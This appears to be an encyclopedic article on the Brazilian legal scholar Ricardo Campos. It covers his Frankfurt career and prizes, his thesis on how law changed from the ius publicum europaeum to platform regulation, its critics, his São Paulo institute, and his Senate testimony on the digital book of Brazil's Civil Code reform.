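# Ricardo Campos: Brazilian legal scholar in Frankfurt and founder of the Legal Grounds Institute

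## Education and academic career in Brazil and Germany

Ricardo Resende Campos (born 1983) is a Brazilian legal scholar who teaches at Goethe University Frankfurt. He writes on global law, which arises beyond the borders of single states, and on the regulation of online platforms such as social networks, search engines and marketplaces. He also directs the Legal Grounds Institute in São Paulo and practises law. He is not the Ricardo Campos who practises in Lisbon at the firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo.

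Campos's academic career is based in Germany, but much of his public work concerns Brazil. In his speaker's biography for a May 2025 talk, *Infraestruturas de computação em nuvem e soberania digital*, he lists regular appearances at public hearings and on commissions in Brazil's Congress and higher courts. He also lists membership of the Commission of Jurists that prepared a proposed reform of Brazil's Civil Code.

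German training is useful in those settings because Brazilian lawyers often argue with German concepts. One is the horizontal effect of fundamental rights, a doctrine about whether rights such as free expression bind private parties as well as the state. If a social network deletes a user's post, the doctrine bears on whether the company had to respect that user's freedom of expression. An article summarized on the website of IDP, a Brazilian law school, compares how courts in Brazil and Germany have applied the doctrine to content moderation, and concludes that Brazilian law remains unclear on whether the rights should apply directly in such cases. Brazil's general data protection statute of 2018 also closely follows the European Union's regulation. Legislators in Brasília are therefore receptive to hearing from someone who teaches these subjects in Frankfurt.

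### Studies and doctorate

Campos studied law at the Federal University of Juiz de Fora in Minas Gerais, Brazil, at the University of Passau in Bavaria, and at Frankfurt. He then took an LL.M. (a master's degree in law) and a doctorate, both at Frankfurt. The author's note in his *Metamorphosen des globalen Rechts* (2023), the German book version of his thesis, lists these stages in this order but gives no years.

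Campos submitted his doctoral thesis in late 2020 or early 2021, according to the book's preface. Gunther Teubner supervised it, and Thomas Vesting was the second supervisor. Teubner is a legal sociologist best known for using systems theory to study law beyond the state. Systems theory, developed by the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, describes society as separate systems of communication, such as law, politics and the economy, each working by its own logic. Vesting is a public law scholar who works on law and media.

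The thesis combines those two interests. It examines how modern technologies and new means of communication have influenced national and transnational law since the nineteenth century, according to the *Sonder-Newsletter* (2021) of the university's association of friends and patrons, Freunde und Förderer der Goethe-Universität. The association already used the title "Dr. jur." for him there, so he had finished the degree within months of submitting the thesis.

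In the author's note to the Portuguese edition, *Metamorfoses do direito global* (2022), Campos writes that a scholar from the Max Planck institute for legal history and legal theory chaired the examination and that the thesis received the highest mark. The mark is self-reported, though the two prizes that followed make it easy to believe. He also warns Brazilian readers that he wrote and presented the work in German, and that the Portuguese may keep some of that language's cadence.

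### The post at Frankfurt and its English names

When the German book appeared in 2023, Campos was a wissenschaftlicher Mitarbeiter at Frankfurt's chair of public law, law and theory of media. The term has no settled English translation, which has caused some confusion about his rank.

In a German law faculty, a professor holds a chair that comes with a small academic staff, the wissenschaftliche Mitarbeiter. They do research, commonly towards a doctorate or a later qualification, teach classes, and help with the professor's projects and examinations. Their contracts usually run for a fixed term. The post is not a professorship and does not require a doctorate.

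The title *wissenschaftlicher Mitarbeiter* alone does not show how senior somebody is. According to a curriculum vitae on the law faculty's site at Goethe-Universität Frankfurt, one researcher began as a student assistant at the same chair in May 2022, became a wissenschaftlicher Mitarbeiter there in September 2023 and moved to another public law chair in January 2025. Universität Hamburg's page *Dr. Douglas Carvalho Ribeiro* shows that the legal scholar held the title for years while writing his doctorate and kept it afterwards as a postdoctoral researcher.

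Hamburg's English version of that page, *Douglas Carvalho Ribeiro*, uses "Research Associate", which is about the closest English equivalent. Campos's biographies use grander titles. CPDP, a conference on computers, privacy and data protection, lists him as "Assistant Professor (wissenschaftlicher Mitarbeiter)". In the United States, assistant professor is the lowest professorial rank, often with a path to a permanent position. Its nearest German equivalent is Juniorprofessor, a different job from wissenschaftlicher Mitarbeiter. CPDP's version therefore overstates his rank, though readers who know the German term can correct for this. The same biography translates his LL.M. as an "M.A.", so the problem seems to be loose translation more than a specific claim about the post.

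The term "Lecturer" comes from the English edition of Campos's thesis, *Metamorphoses of Global Law*, which Hart Publishing released in October 2025. Abbey's listing for the book describes him as "Lecturer at the Department of Public Law" at Frankfurt. The description is fair because he teaches, but a British reader might take it for a formal grade, since lecturer is a regular academic post in British universities.

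In his May 2025 biography, Campos calls himself a "docente", a Portuguese word for a teacher in higher education at any level. The caption of an IDP photograph from a Frankfurt course on constitutional jurisdiction in Brazil and Germany names "Professors" Thomas Vesting, Gilmar Mendes and Ricardo Campos. Mendes is a justice of Brazil's Supreme Federal Court. The caption is good evidence that Campos associates with Vesting and Mendes in Frankfurt, but it doesn't reliably indicate his academic rank, because Brazilians commonly address anyone who teaches at a university as professor.

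The two descriptions from 2025 are the best guide to his recent position. They place him on the teaching staff in public law at Frankfurt, and he lists his fields there as data protection, the regulation of digital services and public law. Neither description mentions a chair or shows whether he is still employed under the German title he had in 2023.

### The Frankfurt legal theory colloquium

Campos's post and a weekly legal theory seminar in the law faculty, the Frankfurter rechtstheoretisches Kolloquium, have both contributed to his standing in Frankfurt. He tells the seminar's history in the preface to the German book.

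By his account, the jurist Franz Böhm founded the seminar after the Second World War with the economist Walter Eucken. Böhm was one of the founders of ordoliberalism, the German school of thought in which the state's main economic task is to set and defend a legal framework for competition. Eucken's part must have been brief, since he held his chair in Freiburg and died in 1950. In the early 1960s the seminar passed to Rudolf Wiethölter, Böhm's successor in the chair, and at the end of the 1990s to Teubner. After Teubner left, Vesting, Wiethölter and Campos continued it, and Teubner occasionally joined them.

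Campos's place on this list is striking because he was a junior scholar and the others were full professors, two of whom had already run the seminar themselves. The account is his own, and he does not say how the three divided the work. However, he wrote it in a book that came from the same faculty, on a page that also names both of his supervisors, who were the people best placed to object if he had exaggerated his role.

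Among the guests, Campos names the philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Axel Honneth, the Egyptologist Jan Assmann, the legal historian Michael Stolleis, the legal theorist Marietta Auer, and Andreas Voßkuhle, then president of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. He writes that teaching beside such people and meeting them in person "humanised" their theories for him and showed him where those theories were weakest.

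He credits the colloquium with three habits of thought in the thesis: working across disciplines, treating law as a constantly changing social phenomenon, and assuming that no grand theory is complete. The third shows in the book's table of contents, where the first chapter tests the theories of Luhmann and then Teubner, and the heading of the part on Teubner has a question mark after "rescue of systems theory". Campos presumably worked among people who expected doctoral students to test their supervisors' theories, since he did so in the opening chapter and received the top mark. In the introduction, he also borrows a phrase Wiethölter liked to repeat, roughly "it can be so, but need not be", to argue that law's development has no built-in direction.

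### Two prizes for one thesis

The thesis won the Werner Pünder Prize in 2021 and the European Award for Legal Theory in 2022. Campos writes that the first went to the German version and the second to the English one.

Goethe University's friends' association, Freunde und Förderer der Goethe-Universität, awards the Pünder Prize. It came with 10,000 euros, making it one of the two largest of the six awards, worth 35,500 euros in total, that the association announced that year. It is named after Werner Pünder, a lawyer who opposed the Nazi regime. The regime imprisoned him after he sued the German Reich over the death of a ministry official in the wake of the 1934 Röhm purge, according to Goethe-Universität Frankfurt's *Werner Pünder-Preis*. The law firm Clifford Chance endowed the prize, and by the following year Marie-Lise Weber was funding it alongside the firm, according to the association's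 *Akademische Feier 2022* (2022).

The prize's official theme is "Freiheit und Herrschaft in Geschichte und Gegenwart" (freedom and domination in history and the present), according to Freunde und Förderer der Goethe-Universität's *Werner Pünder-Preis 2022*, the call for the round after 2021. The prize has had this theme since it began in 1987, so the theme also applied to the 2021 round. Other descriptions differ. In the preface, Campos calls it a prize for the best work in the humanities on "freedom in the present", while his 2025 biography and CPDP both describe it as a prize "on the regulation of digital services".

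The preface shortens the official theme, and the later biographies replace it with digital services, a subject from Campos's own work. The winners listed in the same call show that the prize was not specific to that subject. The 2020 prize went to a thesis on agents provocateurs in criminal law, and one of the two 2019 prizes went to a thesis on the Haitian Revolution. Digital services is also an inexact label for Campos's thesis, a work of legal theory that covers a long history before reaching platforms in the last of its six chapters. The relabelling is probably harmless, but it gives Brazilian and Brussels audiences the false impression that a German jury singled him out as an expert on platform regulation.

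The thesis fitted the call's actual theme. The call particularly invites work on the foundations of law, and Campos argues in his introduction that the design of digital technologies now shapes how people exercise their fundamental rights, through rules that did not come from any state. His argument concerns both freedom and who rules.

The European award goes to the best doctoral thesis in legal theory and philosophy of law from any university in Europe, whereas the Pünder Prize is open only to work completed at Frankfurt. The Netherlands Association for Philosophy of Law and Hart Publishing (2019) set out the terms for the 2020 round in *European Award For Legal Theory*. The award is given every two years. Hart, in Oxford, publishes the winning thesis, and the winner has the chance to give a seminar on the LL.M. in Legal Theory at Frankfurt, Campos's own university.

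Edvaldo Moita, another scholar with ties to Brazil, also won the award in 2022. BGHS, his former graduate school at Bielefeld, announced that he received it in September and that the ceremony would take place at Goethe University on 24 November. According to BGHS, Moita had earned a doctorate in sociology in 2021 with a dissertation on noncompliance with law and street vending in Brazil, and had since won a professorship at Fluminense Federal University. Campos mentions the award in a preface he signed on 21 September 2022. The European Academy of Legal Theory, which gives the award, probably honoured two theses in the same round, although the 2020 terms provided for a single best thesis.

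Hart published its edition of Campos's thesis in the academy's book series in October 2025. Winners of the award are promised this publication, so it supports his account of having won, although the book took three years to appear.

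## His books on global law and digital platforms

Campos's main work is his doctoral thesis, published in three languages under the main title *Metamorphoses of Global Law*. He argues that law changes form when a society's technology and organisation change, and that platforms are now forcing such a change. His edited books and later chapters mostly apply parts of this argument to disinformation, platform liability and artificial intelligence.

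Contracorrente in São Paulo published the first edition, in Portuguese, in 2022. Campos subtitled it "sobre a interação entre Direito, tempo e tecnologia", which Hart's English edition of October 2025 translates directly as *On the Interaction of Law, Time, and Technology*. Mohr Siebeck published the German edition in 2023, in a series on the internet and society, with the subtitle *Vom ius publicum europaeum zum ius digitalis* (roughly, "from European public law to digital law"). The German subtitle is more helpful because most of the book is a history running from one to the other.

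### Luhmann's doubt and Teubner's answer

Campos starts from the last sentence of Luhmann's book on law, *Das Recht der Gesellschaft*, where Luhmann suggests that the prominence of law in modern society may be only "a European anomaly" that will weaken as a world society develops. In a few nation states, law had protected the independence of science, art, the economy and education, and had given people a minimum of shared expectations. Luhmann doubted that law would do the same globally.

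Campos traces the doubt to Luhmann's writings of the early 1970s, which distinguish normative from cognitive expectations. People hold on to a normative expectation even when events disappoint it. A seller whose customer does not pay, for example, still insists on payment and sues. People revise a cognitive expectation when it is disappointed, as an engineer does by changing a design that fails a test. Law depends on normative expectations, and Luhmann thought cognitive ones would dominate world society. Global rules would then rely less on enforcement and more on learning and adjustment. Campos asks whether what Luhmann said "may" be true should, thirty years later, be stated as fact.

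Teubner, Campos's supervisor, is more optimistic than Luhmann. He thinks law can keep its structuring role without a state, because areas such as international trade, finance, the internet and football develop their own legal orders and eventually their own constitutions. Campos agrees that law arises outside states, but he thinks Teubner underrated Luhmann's unease. He also thinks neither Luhmann nor Teubner explains well how legal rules mix with technical knowledge and social practice, or how these mixtures form and decay. Campos calls the mixing "hybridisation", and the rest of the book is largely a history of it.

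The second chapter explains what law would have to do in a global society. Campos describes law as a way of binding the future. A contract settles today what two parties can count on next year, although neither knows what next year will bring. This matters most in societies that see the future as open. Campos had already worked on this point in an essay in *Teorias Contemporâneas do Direito* (Fortes, Campos and Barbosa, 2016), a volume based on a symposium in Rio de Janeiro. The essay draws on the historian Reinhart Koselleck, who argued that between about 1750 and 1850 past experience stopped being a reliable guide to what people should expect. Law had to organise this uncertain future just as it was losing its foundations in religion and tradition.

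### From European states to international organisations

Campos relies on Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who supported the Nazi regime, for his account of the break-up of the old order. Campos thinks Schmitt's bad reputation is deserved, but he uses his work because Schmitt was good at spotting the impersonal social processes that Schmitt himself wanted to stop. In the 2016 essay, Campos sets aside Schmitt's famous theory of the sovereign who decides on the exception and takes up *Der Nomos der Erde*, his history of international law.

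According to Campos's essay, Schmitt asks in that book how Europe could develop an international law with universal claims when no sovereign stood above the states. His answer begins with the decline of a united Christendom in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when territorial states emerged and treated one another as formal equals. Since no higher judge could decide whose cause was just, war became a contest between lawful enemies. Because these enemies had rights, they could make peace with one another, as at Utrecht. Land outside the recognised states, however, did not count as state territory, so European powers could occupy it. Schmitt and Campos call this order the *ius publicum europaeum*.

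It collapsed as sovereignty spread to states outside Europe. Schmitt criticised that spread, whereas Campos treats it as the beginning of the modern world. Campos adds another cause, the growth of large cities within the old states. Cafés, museums and theatres there gave people room to experiment beyond tradition, and publishers, musicians and artists no longer had to depend on a royal court.

The fourth chapter follows the rise of international law as a discipline in the nineteenth century. The key idea is the state as a legal person, an abstract entity that can hold rights and make agreements. Once territories around the world could take this form, their governments could deal with each other through treaties without needing dynastic ties. Campos describes this as a move from the dominance of politics to the dominance of relationships. The result was a web of agreements without a centre,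 in which national and transnational law developed together.

Treaties between states were soon not enough, because railways, telegraph lines and international post needed common technical standards that traditional diplomacy was badly equipped to set. Administrative unions and similar bodies set them instead, through rules that were both legal and technical. This is the "law of organisations" described in the fifth chapter.

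Campos's example there is authors' rights, which he uses to show how organisations came to administer legal rules and how these rights became transnational. New media made it easier to copy and sell a work abroad, but a national copyright applied only within its own country. The classic response was the Berne Convention of 1886, in which states agreed to protect each other's authors and set up a permanent office.

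The 2016 essay ends at this point, with the law of organisations as the new era. Platforms entered the argument later, in the thesis.

### Section 230 and the move to platforms

Newspapers, universities and political parties produced or filtered much of what the public knew in a society of organisations. Platforms let millions of people do so themselves, but the way a company designs its platform determines what spreads. Campos thinks existing legal concepts are poorly suited to this combination of horizontal exchange and vertical control.

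He also argues that law helped to build the platform economy. His main evidence is Section 230, the 1996 US provision that largely shields online services from liability for what their users post. He rejects the idea that platforms grew up in a legal vacuum, a view he attributes to Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*.

If a newspaper prints a reader's letter that falsely accuses a doctor, an editor has chosen to print it, and American law treats the newspaper as a publisher that can be liable along with the writer. A bookshop that sells a book containing the same accusation is a distributor, liable only if it knew or had reason to know about the accusation. Both businesses therefore have some legal reason to care about what they print or sell.

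American courts first tried to fit online services into these categories. In 1991 a federal court treated CompuServe, which did not review the posts, as a distributor. In 1995 a New York state court treated Prodigy, which did moderate its message boards, as a publisher. A company could therefore increase its legal risk by moderating its service. Congress responded with Section 230, under which a service does not count as the publisher or speaker of what others post. It also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

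If the accusation now appears on a social network, the doctor can sue the user who wrote it but generally not the platform, even after reporting the post. The platform can leave the post up, delete it or show it to fewer people under its own rules, which it enforces mostly with software.

For Campos, the important effect is on what he calls the collective dimension of communication, meaning the conditions under which a whole public forms its opinions, and not on the doctor's reputation alone. Newspapers and broadcasters shaped those conditions within national law. Under Section 230, he argues, those conditions moved outside the administrative law of the nation state and became subject to self-regulation that works across borders. Other legal systems then adapted the model.

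Gilmar Mendes, the Supreme Federal Court justice who has taught alongside Campos in Frankfurt, gives a similar account in a lecture printed in Justiça & Cidadania (2023). In the first, traditional paradigm he describes, intermediaries have weak liability and platforms do most of the moderation through their own rules. So the account of Section 230 is fairly conventional, at least in Campos's circle. Campos is more distinctive in placing Section 230 at the end of a history that runs from Schmitt's Europe through the technical unions.

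### What the state and code would each do

The book proposes hybrid regulation, which the publisher's text for the English edition defines as a mixture of external "political-constitutional" regulation and self-regulation by digital code.

Campos's argument rests on how platforms control behaviour. Traditional law sets rules, and courts deal with people who break them. A platform can act earlier, through its technical protocols, its data on each user and rules that enforce themselves. For example, its software can block an upload before it breaks a rule. Campos infers that state courts cannot supervise platforms' rules in the usual way. He wants to build legal protection into the platforms themselves, through digital arbitration courts and a procedure that connects them to state courts.

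For the doctor, this would presumably mean a complaint to the platform, then a hearing before a digital arbitrator, with a state court as a last resort. The state would keep the constitutional framework and secure minimum protection for individuals and the public sphere, while code would apply rules to posts day to day. Campos calls this approach "proceduralisation" because the law prescribes how platforms must reach decisions more than what they should decide. He wants those procedures to protect an impersonal process of opinion formation as well as the people in a particular dispute.

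The hard part is fitting the two kinds of court together. If state courts could rehear every case, they would soon face the caseload the scheme is meant to avoid. But if they checked only whether the arbitrator followed the procedure, whoever designs the procedure would have a lot of power.

### Edited volumes and work on AI

Campos developed his ideas on regulation in books he edited with others. The most practical of these, *Fake news e regulação* (Abboud, Nery Jr. and Campos, 2021), deals with disinformation. The 2021 volume is the third edition of a book first published in 2019 and contains nineteen chapters. Two Supreme Court justices of the time contributed. José Antonio Dias Toffoli wrote a chapter, and Luís Roberto Barroso co-wrote the preface.

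Campos co-wrote two of the chapters, one with Georges Abboud and the other with the legal scholar Juliano Maranhão. Both chapters are about regulated self-regulation, in which the state sets duties and supervises while companies or industry bodies work out and apply the details. The book also includes a chapter by Karl-Heinz Ladeur on "cyber courts" for people whose rights are violated online, an idea similar to Campos's arbitration courts.

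The same volume includes a Portuguese text of Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, the nearest thing to a working model. The act required large social networks to remove manifestly unlawful posts, generally within 24 hours of a complaint, and let them refer harder cases to a recognised self-regulatory body. The state defined what was unlawful and recognised the body, so it had much more control than the phrase "self-regulation by code" suggests.

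In *Demokratie und Öffentlichkeit im 21. Jahrhundert*, Spiecker gen. Döhmann, Westland and Campos (2022) brought the Brazilian case to German readers. In the preface they call Brazil an early laboratory for digital opinion formation, since its 210 million people used social media heavily under minimal regulation. Campos's own chapter is about intermediary liability. According to the preface, he analyses the legal framework that made possible the kind of online campaign that helped Jair Bolsonaro win the presidency in 2018. This applies the argument about Section 230 to a second country, where platforms' political influence also depended on an earlier legal choice.

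His work on AI continues this line of argument. *Digital Constitutionalism* (Spiecker gen. Döhmann, Schertel Mendes and Campos, 2025) collects papers from a March 2023 workshop in Frankfurt on how constitutional principles apply to digital technology. Campos's chapter, "A Necessary Cognitive Turn in Digital Constitutionalism", presents regulated self-regulation as a mechanism for governing AI and compares legal systems. The title recalls Luhmann's speculation that cognitive expectations would displace normative ones in world society, which Campos turns into a recommendation to regulators.

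The 2016 volume with Pedro Fortes and Samuel Barbosa is more theoretical. It grew out of a meeting of Brazilian and German scholars in March 2015 and includes essays by Teubner, Vesting and Ladeur, so it introduced Campos's Frankfurt circle to Brazilian readers. He and Abboud worked together again on *Constitucionalismo Global*, which covers constitutional law on a global scale, a subject close to that of the thesis.

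### Pedrosa's criticism

The most detailed response to the thesis comes from Lauricio Pedrosa, a professor of civil law at the State University of Santa Cruz in Bahia. His paper on the state's role in platform regulation appears in *Direito, Governança e Novas Tecnologias IV*, a conference volume edited by Bezerra, Barreto Junior and colleagues (2025). He takes the Portuguese edition as his theoretical starting point and summarises it at length, but rejects most of its conclusions about platforms.

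Pedrosa's best objection starts from Campos's own historical claim that law was crucial in building the platforms. He asks what stops the same law from regulating them. He points out that states enforce intellectual property rigorously across borders, so a business's global reach cannot by itself explain weak privacy protection. Platforms also depend on national territory more than they appear to, because much of the data they collect concerns people's habits, location and language in a particular country.

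Pedrosa also rejects Campos's suggestion that platforms are balancing private and public interests. Companies know far more about users than users know about them, and they profit from influencing what users do. He thinks giving such companies regulatory power would legitimise abuse, and that better procedures would not solve this. He borrows the term "procedural fetishism" from the legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute for the belief that a fair process makes a rule acceptable whatever its content. He would rather have binding treaties, stricter competition law and a ban on requiring users to provide unrelated data in exchange for access.

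Pedrosa fairly corrects Campos's reading of Zuboff. Zuboff writes of "relative lawlessness", which is compatible with law having played a part, so Campos disagrees with her less than he suggests.

Pedrosa is less fair about Campos's proposal. He often argues as if Campos wanted platforms to regulate themselves, although his own summary describes a hybrid order with a role for state courts. He also concedes that the proposals would do less harm if users had real power in the companies' governance, which suggests that he objects partly to who controls the procedure. He cites Zalnieriute's report of 26 studies of European and American privacy laws, none of which found a significant effect on the protection of personal data. Pedrosa takes this as a sign that the laws are largely symbolic, but it is also a reason to share Campos's doubts about conventional legislation.

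Pedrosa's paper shows that the thesis has readers outside Campos's immediate circle, but one hostile conference paper is weak evidence of wider influence. IDP's *Metamorphoses of Law in the Global Digital Society* (2023) announces an online lecture on the book's theme. Campos was the speaker, so the announcement is evidence of his efforts to promote the argument, with little indication of how others received it.

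### How far the history supports the proposal

The history supports a modest version of hybrid regulation. It gives good reason to think that states have never made all the rules that matter and that technical bodies can produce workable law across borders. If the chapter on organisations is right, it should not seem strange that a body other than a court might settle disputes about online posts.

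The nineteenth-century international unions are a weaker precedent for putting legal protection inside the platforms. Governments formed the telegraph union of 1865, the postal union of 1874 and the Berne union by treaty, to coordinate a service or protect a right. A social network is a company with shareholders, and it has a stake in the disputes that its arbitrators would decide. The unions therefore better support the case for arbitration bodies that public authorities create or certify.

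Section 230 also proves less than Campos needs. It shows that a legislature released platforms from responsibility, not that legislatures cannot hold them responsible. The provision leaves intellectual property law untouched, and in 1998 Congress created a separate system for copyright, under which hosts that want protection from liability must remove infringing material after a proper notice. The same companies, using similar technology, therefore had a duty to respond to a film studio but not to the doctor, and the difference was political. This is awkward for a book whose previous chapter is about authors' rights, and it gives Pedrosa's objection more support than he gave it himself.

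Campos says in his introduction that he does not aim to sketch a normative or institutional design for global society, so his history of how law changed cannot settle how it ought to change next. The last chapter needs a separate argument about which rights deserve protection and who can be trusted to protect them, which an emphasis on procedure tends to postpone. Campos does present his ideas there as possible directions, and the history can support little more than that.

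Later legislation arguably supports his argument better than nineteenth-century history does. The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires most larger platforms to handle complaints internally and lets users take disputes to outside bodies certified by national regulators. Those bodies cannot impose binding decisions, and users can still go to court. This resembles the layered system Campos had in mind when he submitted the thesis in 2020 or 2021, and he deserves some credit for anticipating it. But legislators created the EU system, and regulators, not the platforms, decide which outside bodies qualify.

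## The Legal Grounds Institute, legal practice and work with Brazil's Congress

Campos has taken his views on regulation into Brazilian public life mainly through a think tank in São Paulo and a seat on the commission that drafted a reform of the Civil Code. He says he also wrote the first draft of a national law on children's safety online.

### The institute and its names

The Legal Grounds Institute studies law and new technology, often by comparing Brazil with other countries. *Legal Ground Institute*, a record of one researcher's membership from March 2025 to March 2026 by the Brussels university VUB, describes it as a think tank on public policy, digital regulation and innovation.

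*Núcleo Digitalização das Serventias*, the Legal Grounds Institute's July 2024 call for researchers, lists Campos as the institute's director. It names several partners but no founder or funder. Campos may well have founded the institute, but "director" is the safer title because the call uses it.

The call links to an earlier study of data protection in property registration, stored in a July 2020 folder on the website of an "Instituto LGPD". That was probably the same organisation under an earlier name. If so, its work goes back to at least 2020.

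The name may since have changed again. In his May 2025 biography, Campos calls himself director of the "Legal Fronts Institute". In Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025), the official transcript of a hearing that October, the chair introduces him as president of the "Instituto Legal Fronts". The first could be a misprint, and the chair could have read out a biography with the same mistake, but a new name or a related body seems more likely.

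### Data protection in notary and registry offices

The institute's most detailed work concerns Brazil's notary and registry offices, the *cartórios*. Private professionals run them on behalf of the state, under court supervision. The offices register births, marriages and deaths, authenticate documents and keep the land registers. They therefore hold personal data on almost everyone in the country, and much of it is supposed to be public.

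Land registers show why this is difficult. Someone buying a flat needs to know who owns it and whether a bank has a claim on it, so Brazilian law lets anyone request a certificate from the register without giving a reason. The certificate can also reveal the owner's taxpayer number and marital status. Collecting such details in bulk was slow and expensive when people had to visit a counter and pay for each certificate, but online access makes it much easier. But the data protection statute requires a legitimate purpose for every use of personal data, so the offices must work out how much to disclose and to whom.

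In 2022 the National Council of Justice, which oversees these offices, issued rules on applying the statute to them. The Legal Grounds Institute reports that it took an active part in the national discussion. It published the property study with the Brazilian institute of property registration and ran open webinars with the national association of notaries and registrars. In July 2024 it was preparing a free book on the new rules. The institute does not claim credit for any particular rule, so its influence is hard to judge, but the partnerships suggest the profession found the work useful.

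The 2024 call was for a new study group that Campos would lead on the digitisation of these offices. Its format was closer to a postgraduate seminar than to a research department with its own staff. It had five places, at least two of them for women, and was due to meet online for 90 minutes every fortnight. Members had to attend three quarters of the meetings to earn a certificate, and the institute encouraged them to write articles that it would publish.

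Another group, the institute's centre for civil law and new technologies, worked on the Civil Code reform. One of its subgroups prepared proposals on tokenisation, which means representing a right as a tradable digital token. In Brazil, ownership of land normally passes when the registry records the transfer, so someone who buys a token that stands for a flat does not own the flat unless the law connects the token to the register. The institute sent suggestions to the Commission of Jurists, on which Campos sat.

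### Legal practice and the bar school

An undated CPDP biography lists Campos as a partner at Opice Blum, Bruno e Vainzof, a São Paulo law firm. It probably dates from before the autumn of 2022, because it includes his 2021 prize but not his 2022 one. A short speaker's biography from May 2025 does not mention the firm. He may have left by then, but a biography that short might not list every post.

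In the later biography, Campos describes himself as a legal consultant and *parecerista*, a writer of formal legal opinions. Brazilian litigants often commission such opinions from academics and file them in court to support their case. The author works for the client, unlike a court-appointed expert. Clients pay partly for the author's academic standing, so a post in Frankfurt is an advantage.

He was also coordinator of digital law at the OAB's national school, through which Brazil's bar association offers further training to lawyers. The latest record of both this role and his opinion writing is from May 2025.

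The biography accompanied a talk on 27 May 2025 about cloud computing infrastructure and digital sovereignty, a subject close to that of his thesis. Digital sovereignty usually concerns how much control a country keeps over its data and public services when they run on foreign companies' servers. Keeping the servers in Brazil does not fully secure that control, because a 2018 US statute lets American authorities demand data from American providers wherever it is stored.

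### The Commission of Jurists

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, set up the commission in 2023 to update the Civil Code of 2002. The code covers most of private law, including contracts, property, family and inheritance. Luis Felipe Salomão, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and its members divided into groups by subject.

According to *Processo de Atualização do Código Civil* (2025), from the Brazilian lawyers' institute IAB, Campos belonged to the digital law group with Laura Porto and Laura Schertel Mendes, who later co-edited *Digital Constitutionalism* with him. As the group's rapporteur, Porto had the main responsibility for the text.

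The members were outside experts who could propose a law but not vote on it. According to IAB's *Atualização do Código Civil Brasileiro* (2026), they spent eight months considering 280 suggestions from the public and writing a draft that would amend or repeal 897 of the code's 2,063 articles and add 300 provisions. They sent it to the Senate in April 2024, and Pacheco introduced it as Bill 4/2025.

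The draft adds a new "book", or main division, on digital civil law. It has 89 articles, according to Menna Barreto (2026) in *O Livro de Direito Digital na reforma do Código Civil*. The new book's ten chapters cover topics including electronic signatures, digital contracts, children online, artificial intelligence and the duties of platforms. For example, large platforms would have to assess systemic risks and open channels for users to contact them.

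Porto's clearest example in the Senate was digital inheritance. If someone died leaving bitcoin and private messages, the bitcoin would pass to the heirs but the messages would stay confidential, which would also protect the living people who wrote some of them. Brazilian courts now decide such cases one by one, with inconsistent results.

According to Menna Barreto, the bill was before a temporary Senate committee in January 2026. Neri and Crepaldi still treat it as pending in a law firm's note that cites sources from April 2026. The Senate may have acted since, but the bill would also need the Chamber of Deputies' approval.

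### The case for a separate digital book

Campos defended the digital book before the committee on 16 October 2025, as an invited speaker with ten minutes to speak. According to the Senado Federal's record, he said he had lived in Germany for sixteen years and taught there for ten, and that his job on the draft was to bring the best global practices to each chapter.

His main argument was that Brazil's digital rules are scattered across special statutes and administrative regulations. A book in the Civil Code would give them a "spine", a small set of common principles that judges could use to interpret the separate laws, which would remain in place. He added that the present code's framework dates from the 1970s and 1980s, when fewer than 5% of Brazilians had a telephone line.

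Critics of the draft often object that digital matters cut across the whole code and belong in its existing parts. Campos agreed that many do, but answered that some exist only because of digital technology, such as electronic signatures and the removal of a person's name from search results.

This is a reasonable defence of new rules, though it does less to justify a separate book. Campos's other argument was weaker. He said he likes to ask opponents how often they have used inheritance law in their lives, and then how often they use digital law in a day. But frequent use doesn't justify a separate book of the Civil Code for digital law any more than it would for electricity.

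Carlos Affonso Souza, a law professor in Rio de Janeiro, set out the alternative in *Atualização do Código Civil* (2025), the slides for his evidence at the same hearing. He asked whether electronic contracts could go under contracts, digital goods under goods and digital inheritance under inheritance. He worried that a separate book would encourage lawyers to treat the internet as an exception to ordinary principles.

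Souza also found signs of this problem in the draft, according to the Senado Federal transcript. The draft treats digital inheritance differently in two places. One article names WhatsApp and Skype, although Skype had already closed and the code is meant to last for decades. Pacheco, who chaired the hearing, thought some of these points deserved the senators' attention, and one of the commission's two general rapporteurs agreed with part of the criticism.

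German practice supports Souza's view. When Germany introduced rules on contracts for digital products in 2022, its legislators put them in the Civil Code's existing book on obligations. Campos's experience abroad therefore supports the content of the Brazilian rules better than it supports their arrangement.

Campos told the senators that Brazil had a chance to lead the world and that everything in the book was in line with international practice. Both claims could be true if the book only arranges existing practices in a new way, but the chapter on neurorights makes this hard to maintain. Neurorights protect people's brain data and mental life from technologies that can read or influence brain activity. Campos pointed out that Chile and other countries already debate them. Souza replied that the draft's list follows one scholar, Rafael Yuste of Columbia University, and that others dispute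 it. Since the field is also young, the list can hardly be called an established best practice.

Campos was more practical on electronic signatures. Brazilian law recognises several levels of security, and he said that the widely used "advanced" level often relies on personal details that fraudsters can find in public databases or at the reception desks of apartment buildings. He linked this to a scandal over unauthorised deductions from pensions, which a congressional inquiry was investigating that day. The pensioners had not signed anything, he said, so senators should ask which system had allowed the deductions. Stricter signatures, however, would have helped only if the pension agency had checked them before making the deductions.

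He also regretted that the commission had run out of time to deal with credit scoring, and offered to help write a rule on which data a company may use. European law is further ahead. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

The strongest opposition came from José Anchieta da Silva, who spoke for the commercial association of Minas Gerais. He doubted that anyone could codify digital law, thought the German example unsuitable for Brazil and called it a mistake to want to be first. Senator Carlos Portinho was friendlier and accepted a separate book, but asked why the draft had two sets of rules on electronic contracts. Campos saw no contradiction between them and left the details to the contract specialists. According to Senado Federal, the committee returned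 to digital law and AI at its ninth meeting and invited the national industry confederation, among others.

### Article 19 and liability for users' posts

The most politically sensitive part of the digital book concerns Article 19 of the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet statute. Article 19 made platforms liable for most user posts only if they disobeyed a court order to remove them. In June 2025 the Supreme Federal Court narrowed this protection. Souza told the senators that the ruling requires a court order only for crimes against honour, such as defamation. The Civil Code bill would repeal Article 19.

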